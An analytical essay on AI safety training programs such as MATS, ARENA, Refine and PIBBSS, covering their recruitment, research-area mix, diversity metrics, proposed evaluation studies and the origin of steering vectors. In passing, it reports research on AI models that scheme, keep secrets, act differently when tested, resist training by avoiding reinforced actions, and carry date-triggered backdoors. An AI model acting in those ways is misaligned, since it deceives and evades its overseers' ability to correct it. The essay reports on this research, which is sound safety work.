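A researcher's social circle affects which questions seem natural to ask. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a single community held together by online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their view, the ways it recruits people and produces knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career based on what she reads there and then studies papers posted on the same forums. Before reaching a training program, such a student may have met the same view of the danger at every step, without deferring to a mentor.

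That picture is only one way to define the subject. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find it appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how people and organizations in the field think and talk. The definition would cover both a project on biased hiring software and one on a model that schemes against its makers, but a new fellow looking for a stream will find the second much more easily.

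Some of this narrowness was deliberate. Kidd explained in his 2023 post that MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety chat groups, job boards and forums, because it wanted people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk. Informal hiring has a similar effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be vetted and that taking someone he already knows is "just so much easier". When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

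People who share a worry may check one another's evidence less strictly. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI models with studies of ape language from about 50 years ago, when enthusiasm led scientists to read too much into what the animals did. They write that most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The researchers take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments, which a program could teach without changing its subject.

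The community is also less uniform than it looks from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but there was more opposition to such views than expected. However, 17 experts can't represent several hundred trainees, and newcomers may well agree with one another more than their teachers do.

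Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and newer cohorts seem to include more people who had no earlier connection with the community. Critics of insularity should welcome these newcomers, though Habryka regards many of them as worse contributors than the early fellows because they have thought less about why AI is dangerous. If MATS admits them mainly for their skill at machine learning experiments, its range of methods could narrow even though its fellows come from a wider social circle.

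## The case for separate programs to develop new research directions

Some people in the field want ARENA and MATS to continue much as they are, with other programs alongside them to produce new research agendas. They argue that a program designed to make people productive within three months will seldom lead to a new way of seeing the problem, however good its mentors are. The organizers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory held in 2026, argue that when a field hasn't settled its basic concepts, people can predictably produce legible work quickly only by accepting a framing of the problem too early and working within it.

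### Refine

Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI safety company Conjecture, tested this idea in 2022 with a three-month program called Refine. He thought that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution to alignment, so many more people needed to attack the problem from different angles. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he wrote that many newcomers were held back by the mistaken belief that they first had to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning, and that those who started alone could get hardly any feedback. In his announcement of Refine, he wrote that existing programs mostly put participants to work under researchers with established directions.

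Refine was for conceptual research, which tries to state the problem clearly and propose solutions instead of running experiments. Shimi looked for "relentlessly resourceful" people who were curious about subjects that alignment researchers rarely discuss. He saw earlier experience in alignment as both useful and a drawback, because it can limit which ideas seem sensible. He chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

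The program began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can learn anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, participants repeatedly proposed ideas, got feedback on them and wrote them up. They had no mentor with a research agenda to pass on. Shimi acted as a generalist who could see merits and flaws in almost any approach, and five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the results.

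A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi reviewed it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He had aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and by that measure he scored Refine zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said the program had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

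Shimi blamed the program's design more than the participants. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so there was "no way" he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was also weak in at least one trait that independent research demands, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of working alone. He thought he should have devoted the first weeks to surveying existing research and finding holes in it, because participants took too long to build a detailed picture of the problem.

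Zero successes out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if programs like Refine succeeded with one participant in five, which would be remarkably good, about a third of five-person cohorts would have no successes. Shimi also counted successes within weeks, and a research agenda can take years to develop. Nobody has held five typical MATS fellows to the same standard, and most would presumably fail it too, although standard programs have produced some new methods.

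An early count of Refine's results can miss what its participants do later. One participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, became a director at Timaeus, a research organization. PIBBSS, a fellowship he advises, credits him with starting developmental interpretability by bringing the mathematician Dan Murfet into AI safety. This field studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. It is unclear whether Refine contributed to this, but if it did, its most valuable result was a person who could recognize the value of someone else's idea.

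Shimi decided not to run Refine again, partly because he thought MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual research. That reason looks weaker now, since MATS has shifted from theoretical mentors toward empirical ones. Even in 2022, a participant in MATS's first pilot commented under Shimi's review that the pilot had been more open-ended than the rounds that followed. Shimi had also come to doubt the aim of training people to look for new directions, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he had his own plan for working on that question. This was a good reason for him to spend his time differently, but it doesn't apply to an organizer who has no such plan.

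### Researchers from other disciplines

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship recruits the kind of people Refine failed to reach. The organization that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence. Its organizers expect people who already study intelligent behavior in brains, ecosystems or economies to notice things about AI that machine learning researchers miss.

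In its first round, in summer 2022, PIBBSS had 14 mentors and 20 fellows, who included neuroscientists, philosophers, physicists, biologists and economists. After a six-week reading group on AI risk, the fellows spent twelve weeks on projects connecting their own fields with alignment. One project examined how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. The organizers judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it was equally good.

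The fellows published too little of this progress during the program, and the organizers suspected that academic habits were partly responsible. A scientist whose career depends on papers may hold back a rough idea even though other alignment researchers could already criticize it. The organizers also had trouble attracting legal and political theorists, and fellows with little research experience struggled without more structure.

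PIBBSS's third round, in 2024, had more senior fellows than earlier rounds, and more of their work was ready for publication. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher. More of the 12 projects also dealt with current machine learning systems. A biomedical researcher studied which features of a sparse autoencoder tend to be active together, and a mathematics professor contributed to singular learning theory, which already had its own community and a MATS stream. One mentor praised a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is a respectable result, but other programs in the field also produce such papers. The organizers evidently noticed the shift, since they planned to restore a better balance of research directions in 2025.

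Like MATS fellows, PIBBSS fellows are probably drawn to existing areas because three months is too short to build a new one from nothing. A separate program doesn't remove this pressure unless it also gives fellows more time.

PIBBSS did so in January 2024 with longer posts for "affiliates", and its clearest success came from one affiliate, Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with more than a decade of research experience. Shai applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much a system must remember to predict what comes next. He and his colleagues reported that a transformer trained to predict sequences tracks what can be inferred about their hidden source, and that its internal values represent this information in a geometric pattern. Shai founded a research organization, Simplex, to pursue the idea. According to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, he and Riechers now mentor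 a MATS stream based on this discovery. Supporters of separate programs hope the two kinds of program will fit together in this way, with the standard programs passing on agendas that began outside them.

Shai was not a typical newcomer, though. PIBBSS gave him contacts, money and time, but he already had the training that made the idea possible. His case supports recruiting experienced scientists from other fields more than it supports teaching beginners to invent research agendas.

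The fellowship has since grown. PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni in 2026 and planned a winter cohort of about 20 in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows there receive accommodation and $3,000 a month, which is less than half of MATS's upcoming stipend, so choosing the less conventional program means accepting less money.

### Training in theory

Another way to widen research is to teach different basics. In early 2026, Iliad, which also holds a conference on alignment theory, announced a course called the Intensive. Iliad describes it as a four-week course of 20 one-day modules, with more mathematics and less coding than ARENA. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the organizers select applicants by estimated mathematical strength. Graduates can go on to a mentored fellowship of about three months. Several cohorts started in 2026, so it is too early to know what their members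 will achieve.

Iliad broadens the range of methods newcomers learn, which is a different aim from Refine's. A student who spends a month on established theory and then joins a mentor's project follows much the same path as one who goes from ARENA to MATS. She will learn different exemplars but may become just as attached to them.

Dovetail is a small research group that concentrates on agent foundations. In 2025, with a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, it advertised a 10-week fellowship for roughly four to six people, with a possible extension to a year. In a review of an earlier fellowship, Dovetail's organizer reported that participants had spent most of their time learning the ideas and had little left for research. The same had happened in a three-month project at AI Safety Camp. The organizer expected that a few more months with the same people would make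 results much more likely.

A later cohort did produce some results. Dovetail announced a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who extended a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. His extension covers agents that act partly at random and worlds they can only partly observe. Because it builds on other people's published work, it contributes to a neglected area but doesn't start a new agenda.

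AFFINE went further than either and asked its 30 participants for no output. They didn't believe this at first and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers eventually told them they were there for ambitious theory, "not for anything you can make significant headway on in a month". Participants mostly taught one another, using an app in which they listed topics they could explain. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These ratings show that participants valued the month, but it will take years to find out whether it led any of them to a good idea.

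### Thinking time and new organizations at MATS

A standard program can also try this on a small scale, as Richard Ngo did with the MATS fellows he chose for being content to sit and think. He doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the experiment. AFFINE's experience suggests that fellows may find it hard to believe nobody will judge their output. People on its retreat doubted this even though there were no grades or extensions, and MATS fellows have far better reasons to doubt it.

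MATS's new track for founders, *Founding and Field-Building*, first ran in autumn 2026 and is mainly for starting new organizations. It invites people to build and launch an organization or program with weekly guidance from someone who has already done so. In a stream connected with BlueDot Impact, fellows take one or two weeks to decide what to do and spend the rest of the program doing it. Other streams offer work on start-ups, events or recruitment. A few leave room for research, including one on nuclear risks and information warfare in which fellows can pursue their own questions.

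Its reasoning is almost the reverse of Refine's. Shimi thought the field was short of ideas, whereas MATS says that promising ideas outnumber the managers who could turn them into organizations. Both could be right about different kinds of ideas, since there may be plenty of plans for new evaluation companies but very few new accounts of what alignment requires. The track could help a new agenda survive once someone has thought of it, as Shai's work now has an organization behind it.

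### Objections and replies

Weak feedback is the most obvious problem with these programs. A participant in Refine could spend ten weeks on a confused idea without the quick corrections that coding exercises give. Mathematics helps, because an error in a proof is usually easier to find than one in an informal argument. But a correct theorem, like a correctly identified circuit in a neural network, may have no bearing on alignment. Standard programs give much better feedback on whether work was done properly, but they have no comparable advantage in judging whether it was worth doing.

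People who leave with an unfamiliar agenda may also struggle to find work. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a MATS report from 2024, funders preferred proposals on relatively few existing directions to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". A program that encourages a 24-year-old to spend a year on an odd idea, then leaves her to find the next grant alone, risks her career. Longer posts, such as PIBBSS's affiliateships, reduce that risk, as does recruiting people who already have jobs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who worked on liability for AI catastrophes as a PIBBSS fellow, didn't need a safety organization to hire him afterwards.

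Even the people running a program also find it hard to tell a promising new idea from a poor one. PIBBSS's organizers decided not to publish a detailed evaluation of their first projects, partly because the work was unfinished and partly because its value depended on each mentor's view of the problem. An outside panel like Refine's gives some protection against a mentor's enthusiasm, though established researchers may underrate the work least like their own. A better sign is a prediction that other people can check. For example, computational mechanics implied a particular pattern inside a trained network, and researchers could look for it. That test is unfair to theories about systems nobody has built yet, so a funder who relied on it alone would end up funding more experiments on current models.

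Finally, these programs may become small schools of thought. Lucas Teixeira helped to run Refine before leading research at PIBBSS, where Gietelink Oldenziel joined the board. Another Refine participant, Linda Linsefors, became a mentor at AFFINE, as did Ngo and Mateusz Bagiński, a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. Iliad ran its summer 2026 fellowship with Principles of Intelligence. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, and several small schools still offer more variety than one large one if they really disagree. But when the same few people select participants, teach them and judge their ideas, "unconventional" can come to mean whatever those people find interesting. PIBBSS is best protected against this because many of its fellows bring the standards of another discipline.

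### How many failures one success could justify

Most attempts at a new agenda will fail, so the case for funding them depends on how much a success is worth. As a purely illustrative example, suppose that a serious attempt takes three months as a fellow and a year as an affiliate. PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six, so the attempt would cost about $30,000 + 2 × $50,000 = $130,000. Suppose also that an ordinary three-month project on an existing agenda costs $30,000, and that a failed attempt is worth nothing.

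If one success is worth 50 ordinary projects at $30,000 each, a funder can justify spending up to $1.5 million to get it. That pays for 11 full attempts at $130,000 each, so the funder could accept 10 failures for each success. If the funder can recognize failures after three months and stop paying for them, each one costs only $30,000, and the same budget covers one success and 45 failures.

| Value of one success | Failures justified if all attempts run 15 months | Failures justified if failures stop after 3 months |
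|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary projects | 1 | 5 |
| 50 ordinary projects | 10 | 45 |
| 200 ordinary projects | 45 | 195 |

Stopping early helps a great deal, but it requires judging whether a new idea is good, which is the hardest thing to judge about it. Suppose the funder drops every bad idea but also mistakenly drops half of the good ones. In the middle row, good ideas would then have to make up about one in 23 attempts instead of one in 46. That is still easier than the one in 11 needed when every attempt runs its full length, so even a poor filter is worth having if it removes most of the bad ideas.

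PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by early 2025. If computational mechanics were the only valuable result, it would have to be worth somewhat more than 50 ordinary projects to justify the cost. That assumption is certainly too harsh, since other fellows published useful papers or moved into safety work. The fiftieth paper to apply the same method also probably adds less than the first, so the more of these papers the standard programs produce, the more failures a funder should be willing to accept in search of new research directions.

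## How varied the programs' research is and who decides the mix

Funding an unusual idea makes more sense if the standard programs already produce many similar papers. ARENA teaches all its students the same course, but MATS divides its places among research areas, and that division has changed a lot since 2023.

### Research areas by cohort

In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects at MATS involved evaluations or demonstrations of what a model might do, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. In the next cohort, in winter 2023-24, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified. Kidd gave these figures in the discussion under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues and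 didn't say what the remaining 10% worked on.

The retrospective itself reports shares of talks at that winter's closing symposium instead of shares of people. Interpretability of any kind featured in 52% of the talks, and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. The share of talks was higher than the share of fellows, probably because a talk can feature interpretability even if its main subject is something else. Team size also affects the share of talks, since several people can give one talk, but Nanda's ten fellows worked in pairs, which would have lowered interpretability's share.

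Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented" and planned to move places to evaluations, oversight and control. For summer 2024, MATS aimed for 35% interpretability, 17% evaluations and 27% oversight and control. MATS says that cohort had about 90 fellows and at least four governance mentors, but does not break it down by area.

Fuller figures exist for three later cohorts. MATS sorted the 77 fellows of winter 2024-25 by their mentors' areas. For summer 2025, MATS listed 71 posters by area, and MATS (2026) did the same for 54 posters from winter 2026. Several people can share a poster, so the last two columns of the table are only roughly comparable with the others. "Agency" is MATS's name for work on how ideal agents behave and interact, and how to align them with one another. The category includes agent foundations and research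 on cooperation between AI systems.

| Area | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2024 (plan) | Winter 2024-25 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% | 15% | 31% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% | 30% | 24% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| Agency | 8% | – | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Governance | – | – | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Security | – | – | – | 11% | 7% |
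| Other or unlisted | 13% | 21% | – | – | – |
| Effective number of areas | 3.7–3.8 | 3.7–4.5 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Interpretability's share fell by almost two thirds between winter 2023-24 and summer 2025, then doubled by the following winter. Some of that increase may come from how MATS categorized the posters. Several of the winter 2026 interpretability posters were about whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Of six summer 2025 posters about chains of thought, MATS put three under oversight and control, two under evaluations and one under interpretability. If MATS had put four of the 17 winter 2026 interpretability posters in other areas, interpretability's share would have been 24% instead of 31%.

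For summer 2026 there is only a count of streams. Of the 34 streams open to applicants on the empirical track, MATS put 13 in control and oversight, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 8 in interpretability. The count leaves out Nanda's stream, which has been one of the largest, so interpretability probably had more of the places than the count suggests, which is about a quarter. MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations in autumn 2026.

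### The effective number of areas

The last row of the table combines the shares into a single measure of variety, the effective number of areas. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each area's share. Four areas of equal size give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one area has 97% of the fellows and three others have 1% each, the result is only about 1.1. The sum of the squares is the chance that two fellows picked at random work in the same area.

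For winter 2023-24, the five listed areas give

0.44² + 0.18² + 0.17² + 0.08² + 0.03² ≈ 0.262

If the unlisted 10% all worked in one other area, they would add 0.01 to the sum, and the effective number would be 1 / 0.272, or about 3.7. If they were spread over many small areas, they would add almost nothing, and the effective number would be about 3.8. Either way, two fellows chosen at random had roughly a one in four chance of sharing an area.

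The effective number of areas in the summer 2024 plan is less certain because 21% of the plan is unlisted. The squares of the three listed shares sum to 0.224. The effective number would be 3.7 if the unlisted part were a single area, and about 4.5 if it were split among many tiny ones. So the plan might not have increased variety at all, since MATS intended to give most of interpretability's lost share to oversight and control.

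Much of the apparent improvement in the later figures comes from adding categories. Governance accounts for the rise in winter 2024-25. Without its eight governance fellows, that cohort has an effective number of 3.7, about the same as the winter before, although MATS used finer categories for the earlier cohort, which tends to raise the number. Security became a separate area in summer 2025. Merging it with governance, as MATS did when it grouped its advisors' fields, gives the last three cohorts effective numbers of 4.4, 4.6 and 4.3. MATS did add a new kind of research when it took on governance, but the effective number has shown no clear trend since.

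Even the ranking of the cohorts depends on how the research areas are defined. Evaluations and oversight overlap, since a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities could belong to either. Merging the two lowers summer 2025 from 5.2 to 3.2 and winter 2026 from 4.8 to 3.8, which makes winter 2026 the more varied cohort. A change of half an area between cohorts is therefore too small to take seriously unless it holds under a few reasonable ways of defining the areas.

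### Different areas, same methods

Two fellows in different areas may also be doing very similar work. At least five summer 2025 posters used a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. One poster, under agency, was about groups of coding models that produced unethical solutions. Two were under interpretability, including one in which the models had secrets for an investigator to uncover. The other two were under oversight and control, and one of them was about whether a model could resist training by avoiding the actions that training would reinforce. The research questions differ, but someone who has built one of these models could move to another of the projects fairly easily.

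Steering vectors and probes are similarly widespread. An evaluations poster used both to study how a model represents itself, and an interpretability poster used steering to stop a model from acting as if it were being tested. MATS's list of research from summer 2024 includes a security paper on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. The paper used probes to show that a model can tell past from future events with 90% accuracy, so news from after the model's training could act as a trigger. The effective number counts these projects as different if they fall in different areas.

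The effective number also treats every pair of areas as equally far apart. Governance fellows in winter 2026 surveyed public opinion, compared companies' practices with the European Union's code of practice and looked for gaps in the US Congress's authority over biological attacks that use AI. None of this work resembles an interpretability exercise. Adding ten governance fellows would probably bring in more new methods than moving ten fellows from interpretability to evaluations, regardless of how either change affected the effective number.

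MATS has added mentors faster than fellows, which has made its research more varied in a way that the area shares don't reflect. It had 23 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023-24 and 57 for 98 in summer 2025, so the ratio fell from nearly three fellows per mentor to fewer than two. More mentors usually means more distinct questions within an area, but whether it also means more distinct methods depends on how the mentors themselves learned to do research.

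A better measure would record each part of a project's research recipe. One could then calculate an effective number of tools in the same way as the effective number of areas. Critics who say the programs teach a narrow set of methods are mostly talking about tools, and the two numbers could differ. Summer 2025 might have five effective areas but only three effective tools, or the reverse.

### The field as a whole

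MATS's mix would be less of a concern if other researchers worked mainly on what it leaves out, but this is hard to check because nobody categorizes the whole field in quite the way MATS does. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is organized by research agenda instead of by broad area. One of its entries is pragmatic interpretability, which applies light tools such as steering and probing to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. The entry lists Nanda and Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor, among others. MATS puts this work and the older search for circuits under the same heading, so interpretability researchers could change their methods almost completely without affecting the shares in the table.

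Researchers who apply to be mentors are a rough proxy for the field. For winter 2024-25, 28% of them worked on interpretability, 21% on oversight and control, 17% each on governance and agency, and 16% on evaluations. Their effective number of areas was 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the fellows, so the fellows were slightly less varied by this measure. But mentor applicants aren't a random sample of the field. Researchers whose work divides easily into three-month projects have more reason to apply, and governance researchers have several other fellowships to choose from.

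### What sets the mix

The same cohort is good evidence that MATS itself influences the mix. Interpretability researchers submitted the most applications to mentor, 24, but MATS accepted only seven (29%). It accepted 11 of 18 in oversight and control (61%) and 8 of 14 in evaluations (57%). With numbers this small, the rates could differ by chance, but MATS says it rebalanced the mix deliberately. Interpretability was also the most popular area among applicants to the program at about that time, so MATS reduced its share despite having plenty of potential mentors and fellows.

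The research mix also depends on how many fellows each mentor receives. The seven interpretability mentors had 18 fellows, or 2.6 each, while six governance mentors had eight, or 1.3 each. As a result, interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the fellows. MATS chose the number for each mentor based on advisors' recommendations and ratings, the mentor's preferences and, for returning mentors, feedback from earlier fellows and research managers.

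The choice of advisors who rated the mentors could also have affected the mix. Of the twelve advisors, six worked on some kind of interpretability and six on AI control (some did both), but only one worked on agent foundations. MATS used its discretion over mentors with middling ratings partly to counter any resulting bias, and paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. It accepted 40% of the applicants who worked on agency, close to the overall rate of 44%, so there is little sign that the advisors' backgrounds hurt those applicants. For summer 2025 it added advisors who work on cooperation between AI systems, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, but agency's share stayed at 13%.

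A shortage of mentors has limited governance research at MATS. MATS supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo as governance mentors in winter 2022-23, but neither took fellows beyond the training phase. It approached seven more researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. In 2024 Kidd still called available mentors "clearly a limiting constraint". For winter 2024-25, however, 15 governance researchers applied to mentor and MATS accepted six. After that, a lack of volunteers could not fully explain governance's small share, though MATS may have judged that the other nine were not strong enough.

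Applicants' choices affect who fills the places more than which places are offered. In the final stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 program, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams and 627 to at least one of the 13 control and oversight streams. That is about 76 applicants per interpretability stream and 48 per control and oversight stream. If MATS had followed demand alone, it would have offered more interpretability streams.

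Many applicants were also flexible. The three largest areas had 1,930 final-stage applicants, counting a person once for each area, but only 1,059 people reached that stage, so the average finalist applied in nearly two of the three areas. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of the 108 people who accepted a place joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. But applicants can rank only the streams on the list, so someone who wants to study the linguistics of deception has no way to show it if no mentor offers that topic.

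Employers and funders probably influence the mix mostly through mentors. Before the winter 2023-24 career fair, 23 fellows said which organizations they most wanted to see, and the top choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The size of a cohort depends on how much money MATS can raise, and Rocket and colleagues write that this depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. MATS therefore has good reason to choose mentors whom its donors already like, so a funder can affect the mix without asking for a particular one.

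### How much MATS can steer the field

MATS has worried about its influence for years. In 2023, among other questions about potential mentors, it asked how supporting them would shape the field's ideas and people. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a MATS cohort, then about 60 fellows, was equal to 12% of it. They feared that too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition" of the field.

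One cohort can't change the field's mix of research much by itself. Suppose that 100 of the field's 500 researchers (20%) worked on interpretability and that every fellow then joined the field. A cohort of 60 with 44% in interpretability, as in MATS's most interpretability-heavy winter, would raise the area's share to 22.5%. With 23%, as in the next winter, the share would be 20.4%. The difference is about two percentage points, but it could add up if MATS kept the same mix for several years.

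The field is much larger now. Kidd puts it at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, a figure that seems to include people outside technical research. A cohort of 120 equals 3% to 6% of that. MATS has more influence over time. If 80% of the 630 researchers it had counted by August 2026 stay in the field, as older alumni have, they will make up between an eighth and a quarter of a field that size. MATS also influences people it never admits, because many applicants prepare by studying what the streams work on.

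### Selection or training

Nanda says that fellows often, though not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. Training may narrow their interests, but someone who takes a job in interpretability after three months in that stream may also have applied because she already wanted such a job. MATS could counter a training effect by adding variety to what fellows do once they arrive, but to counter a selection effect it would have to admit different people.

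This question came up in 2024 in the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. A commenter named Akash, who works in AI policy, was struck by how many fellows wanted to join the leading AI companies. Kidd explained that most of them were working in areas where those companies had world-leading teams. He added that their wish to continue might be "overdetermined", because they had been so strongly selected to work on that agenda. Akash replied that people may also choose a research area because they want to work at the companies that pursue it.

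Akash then argued more broadly that the cohort's interests result from MATS's choice of mentors and fellows and are "not an immutable characteristic of the world". He gave the example of the ERA fellowship, which planned to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance, including technical governance. Kidd replied that he had tried hard to find governance mentors and that programs like ERA already made good use of those available.

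Akash and Kidd were partly answering different questions. Akash was right that MATS could choose another mix, since it cut interpretability's share a few months later. Kidd had good evidence that MATS couldn't simply choose to have much more governance research that year. Neither point shows whether the program changes fellows' interests. MATS could steer the whole field without changing anyone's mind, by giving money, mentors and contacts to people who favor one area and turning away those who favor another.

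Most fellows expected that they would have done something quite different without the program. At the start of winter 2023-24, only 37% said they would have been doing independent alignment research, with or without a mentor, while 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment. Admitting someone from the second group to an interpretability stream adds an interpretability researcher to the field, even if her interests never change.

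ARENA has some evidence that interests do change. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, 18 said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the shift significant. The group's average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. But ARENA doesn't report what the goals changed from or to. Its count would include both a particle physicist who decides to leave academia and an interpretability enthusiast who decides to work on evaluations. People who set aside five weeks to try a new field are also likely to be reconsidering their careers already.

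### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Separating the two effects would require comparing people who got in with similar people who didn't. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a post by a professional evaluator who audited 17 programs including MATS and ARENA, points out that some study designs use past data and could be cheap without slowing the programs down. MATS is well placed to do this because it already has applications, mentors' ratings and alumni publications from several cohorts.

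Comparing empirical applicants who narrowly reached the final stage in summer 2026 with those who narrowly missed it would reveal very little about the program. A score decided who reached that stage. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that applicants in the lowest three fifths of scores almost never went through and nearly everyone in the top fifth did, so there was a fairly sharp cutoff somewhere in between. But MATS also found that mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring people who reached the final stage, so someone just above the cutoff was nearly as unlikely to become a fellow as someone just below it.

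Each stream ranked its own applicants, so MATS could make a much better comparison between the last people to receive offers from a stream and the first people on its waiting list. Both groups wanted to work with the same mentor and had impressed that mentor to a similar degree. This comparison would also suit a study of careers.

It would need four steps:

1. Before looking at any results, record each person's earlier research areas and methods from the application.
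2. Two years later, collect everything that both groups have produced, including papers, forum posts and code.
3. Have people who don't know who was admitted identify the area of each project and the parts of its research recipe.
4. Measure how many people in each group work in the stream's area, how many use the mentor's main tools, and how varied each group's areas and tools are.

Suppose 60% of fellows use their mentor's main tool two years later, compared with 45% of people on the waiting list and 20% of similar researchers who never applied to the stream. The 15-point gap between fellows and the waiting list would be the estimated effect of training. The other 25 points would come from differences between people who wanted to join the stream and people who didn't. MATS could still have caused some of those differences, because people may have learned the tool in order to apply.

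One cohort is too small for a firm answer. With about 60 people in each group, roughly the size of the waiting list, a study would detect a true difference of 15 percentage points only a little over a third of the time. With four such cohorts combined, that rises to about nine times in ten. MATS wouldn't have to wait for all four. Two years have already passed since summer 2024, so it could start with that cohort if the old rankings are complete enough.

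Some people on the waiting list will get in when others decline, or will reapply and join a later cohort. MATS should still count them in the group they started in. Otherwise the most determined people would move from the waiting-list group to the admitted group, and the two groups would no longer be alike. People who leave the field are harder to account for because they publish nothing to classify. Kidd thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job. The study should therefore report how many of all the original applicants work in each area, as well as the mix among those who stay. Counting only those who stay could miss MATS's main effect, which may be to keep people in the field.

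A lottery would remove the remaining differences between the groups. J-PAL's *Randomization’s capacity for flexibility*, a guide from a research center known for randomized trials, describes how the selective training program Pursuit kept its usual standards by randomizing only people who had passed the final interview. MATS could do something similar by asking each mentor to name two or three applicants they would be equally happy to take for the last place, then drawing one at random. Since the mentor would have no preference among them, the draw should do little harm to the research.

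Kidd has discussed randomizing the applicants for a whole cohort, and he thinks the main risk is to the wider world, which might lose valuable safety research, rather than to the participants. A lottery for only the last place in each stream would put far less of that research at risk. He also argues that programs like MATS are hard to evaluate because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk, and the available substitutes may be misleading. That is a serious problem for measuring how much good MATS does, but much less of one here, because people's publications show which areas they work in and which tools they use.

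## New methods from trainees and the replacement of old ones in curricula

MATS fellows have helped develop several methods that alignment researchers now use widely, and ARENA has turned some of these into exercises. This suggests that the programs do more than pass on existing methods. They could still be narrow, because a trainee's invention may differ little from what she learned, and a new method can itself become a standard recipe within a year or two.

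### Steering vectors

In *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, Turner and Cloud count "pioneering steering vectors for use in LLMs" among the achievements of their MATS stream. They connect the first paper from this work with Lisa Thiergart, a fellow in MATS's third cohort (winter 2022-23).

Alex Turner had the original idea. In January 2023 Turner, who had until then worked mostly on theory, was studying a network that guides a mouse through a maze toward cheese. Turner compared the network's internal values on two runs and found that subtracting the difference made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. The method had worked in only a few mazes, but Turner gave it a 60% chance of being a big deal for language models. An observation by Peli Grietzer, a member of Turner's MATS team, led to a second vector, and the team then moved on to GPT-2-XL, a larger version of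 the model in ARENA's exercises.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran the model once on the word "Love" and once on the word "Hate", and subtracted the internal values at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, c, and added it while the model read a new prompt:

steered value = original value + c × (value on "Love" − value on "Hate")

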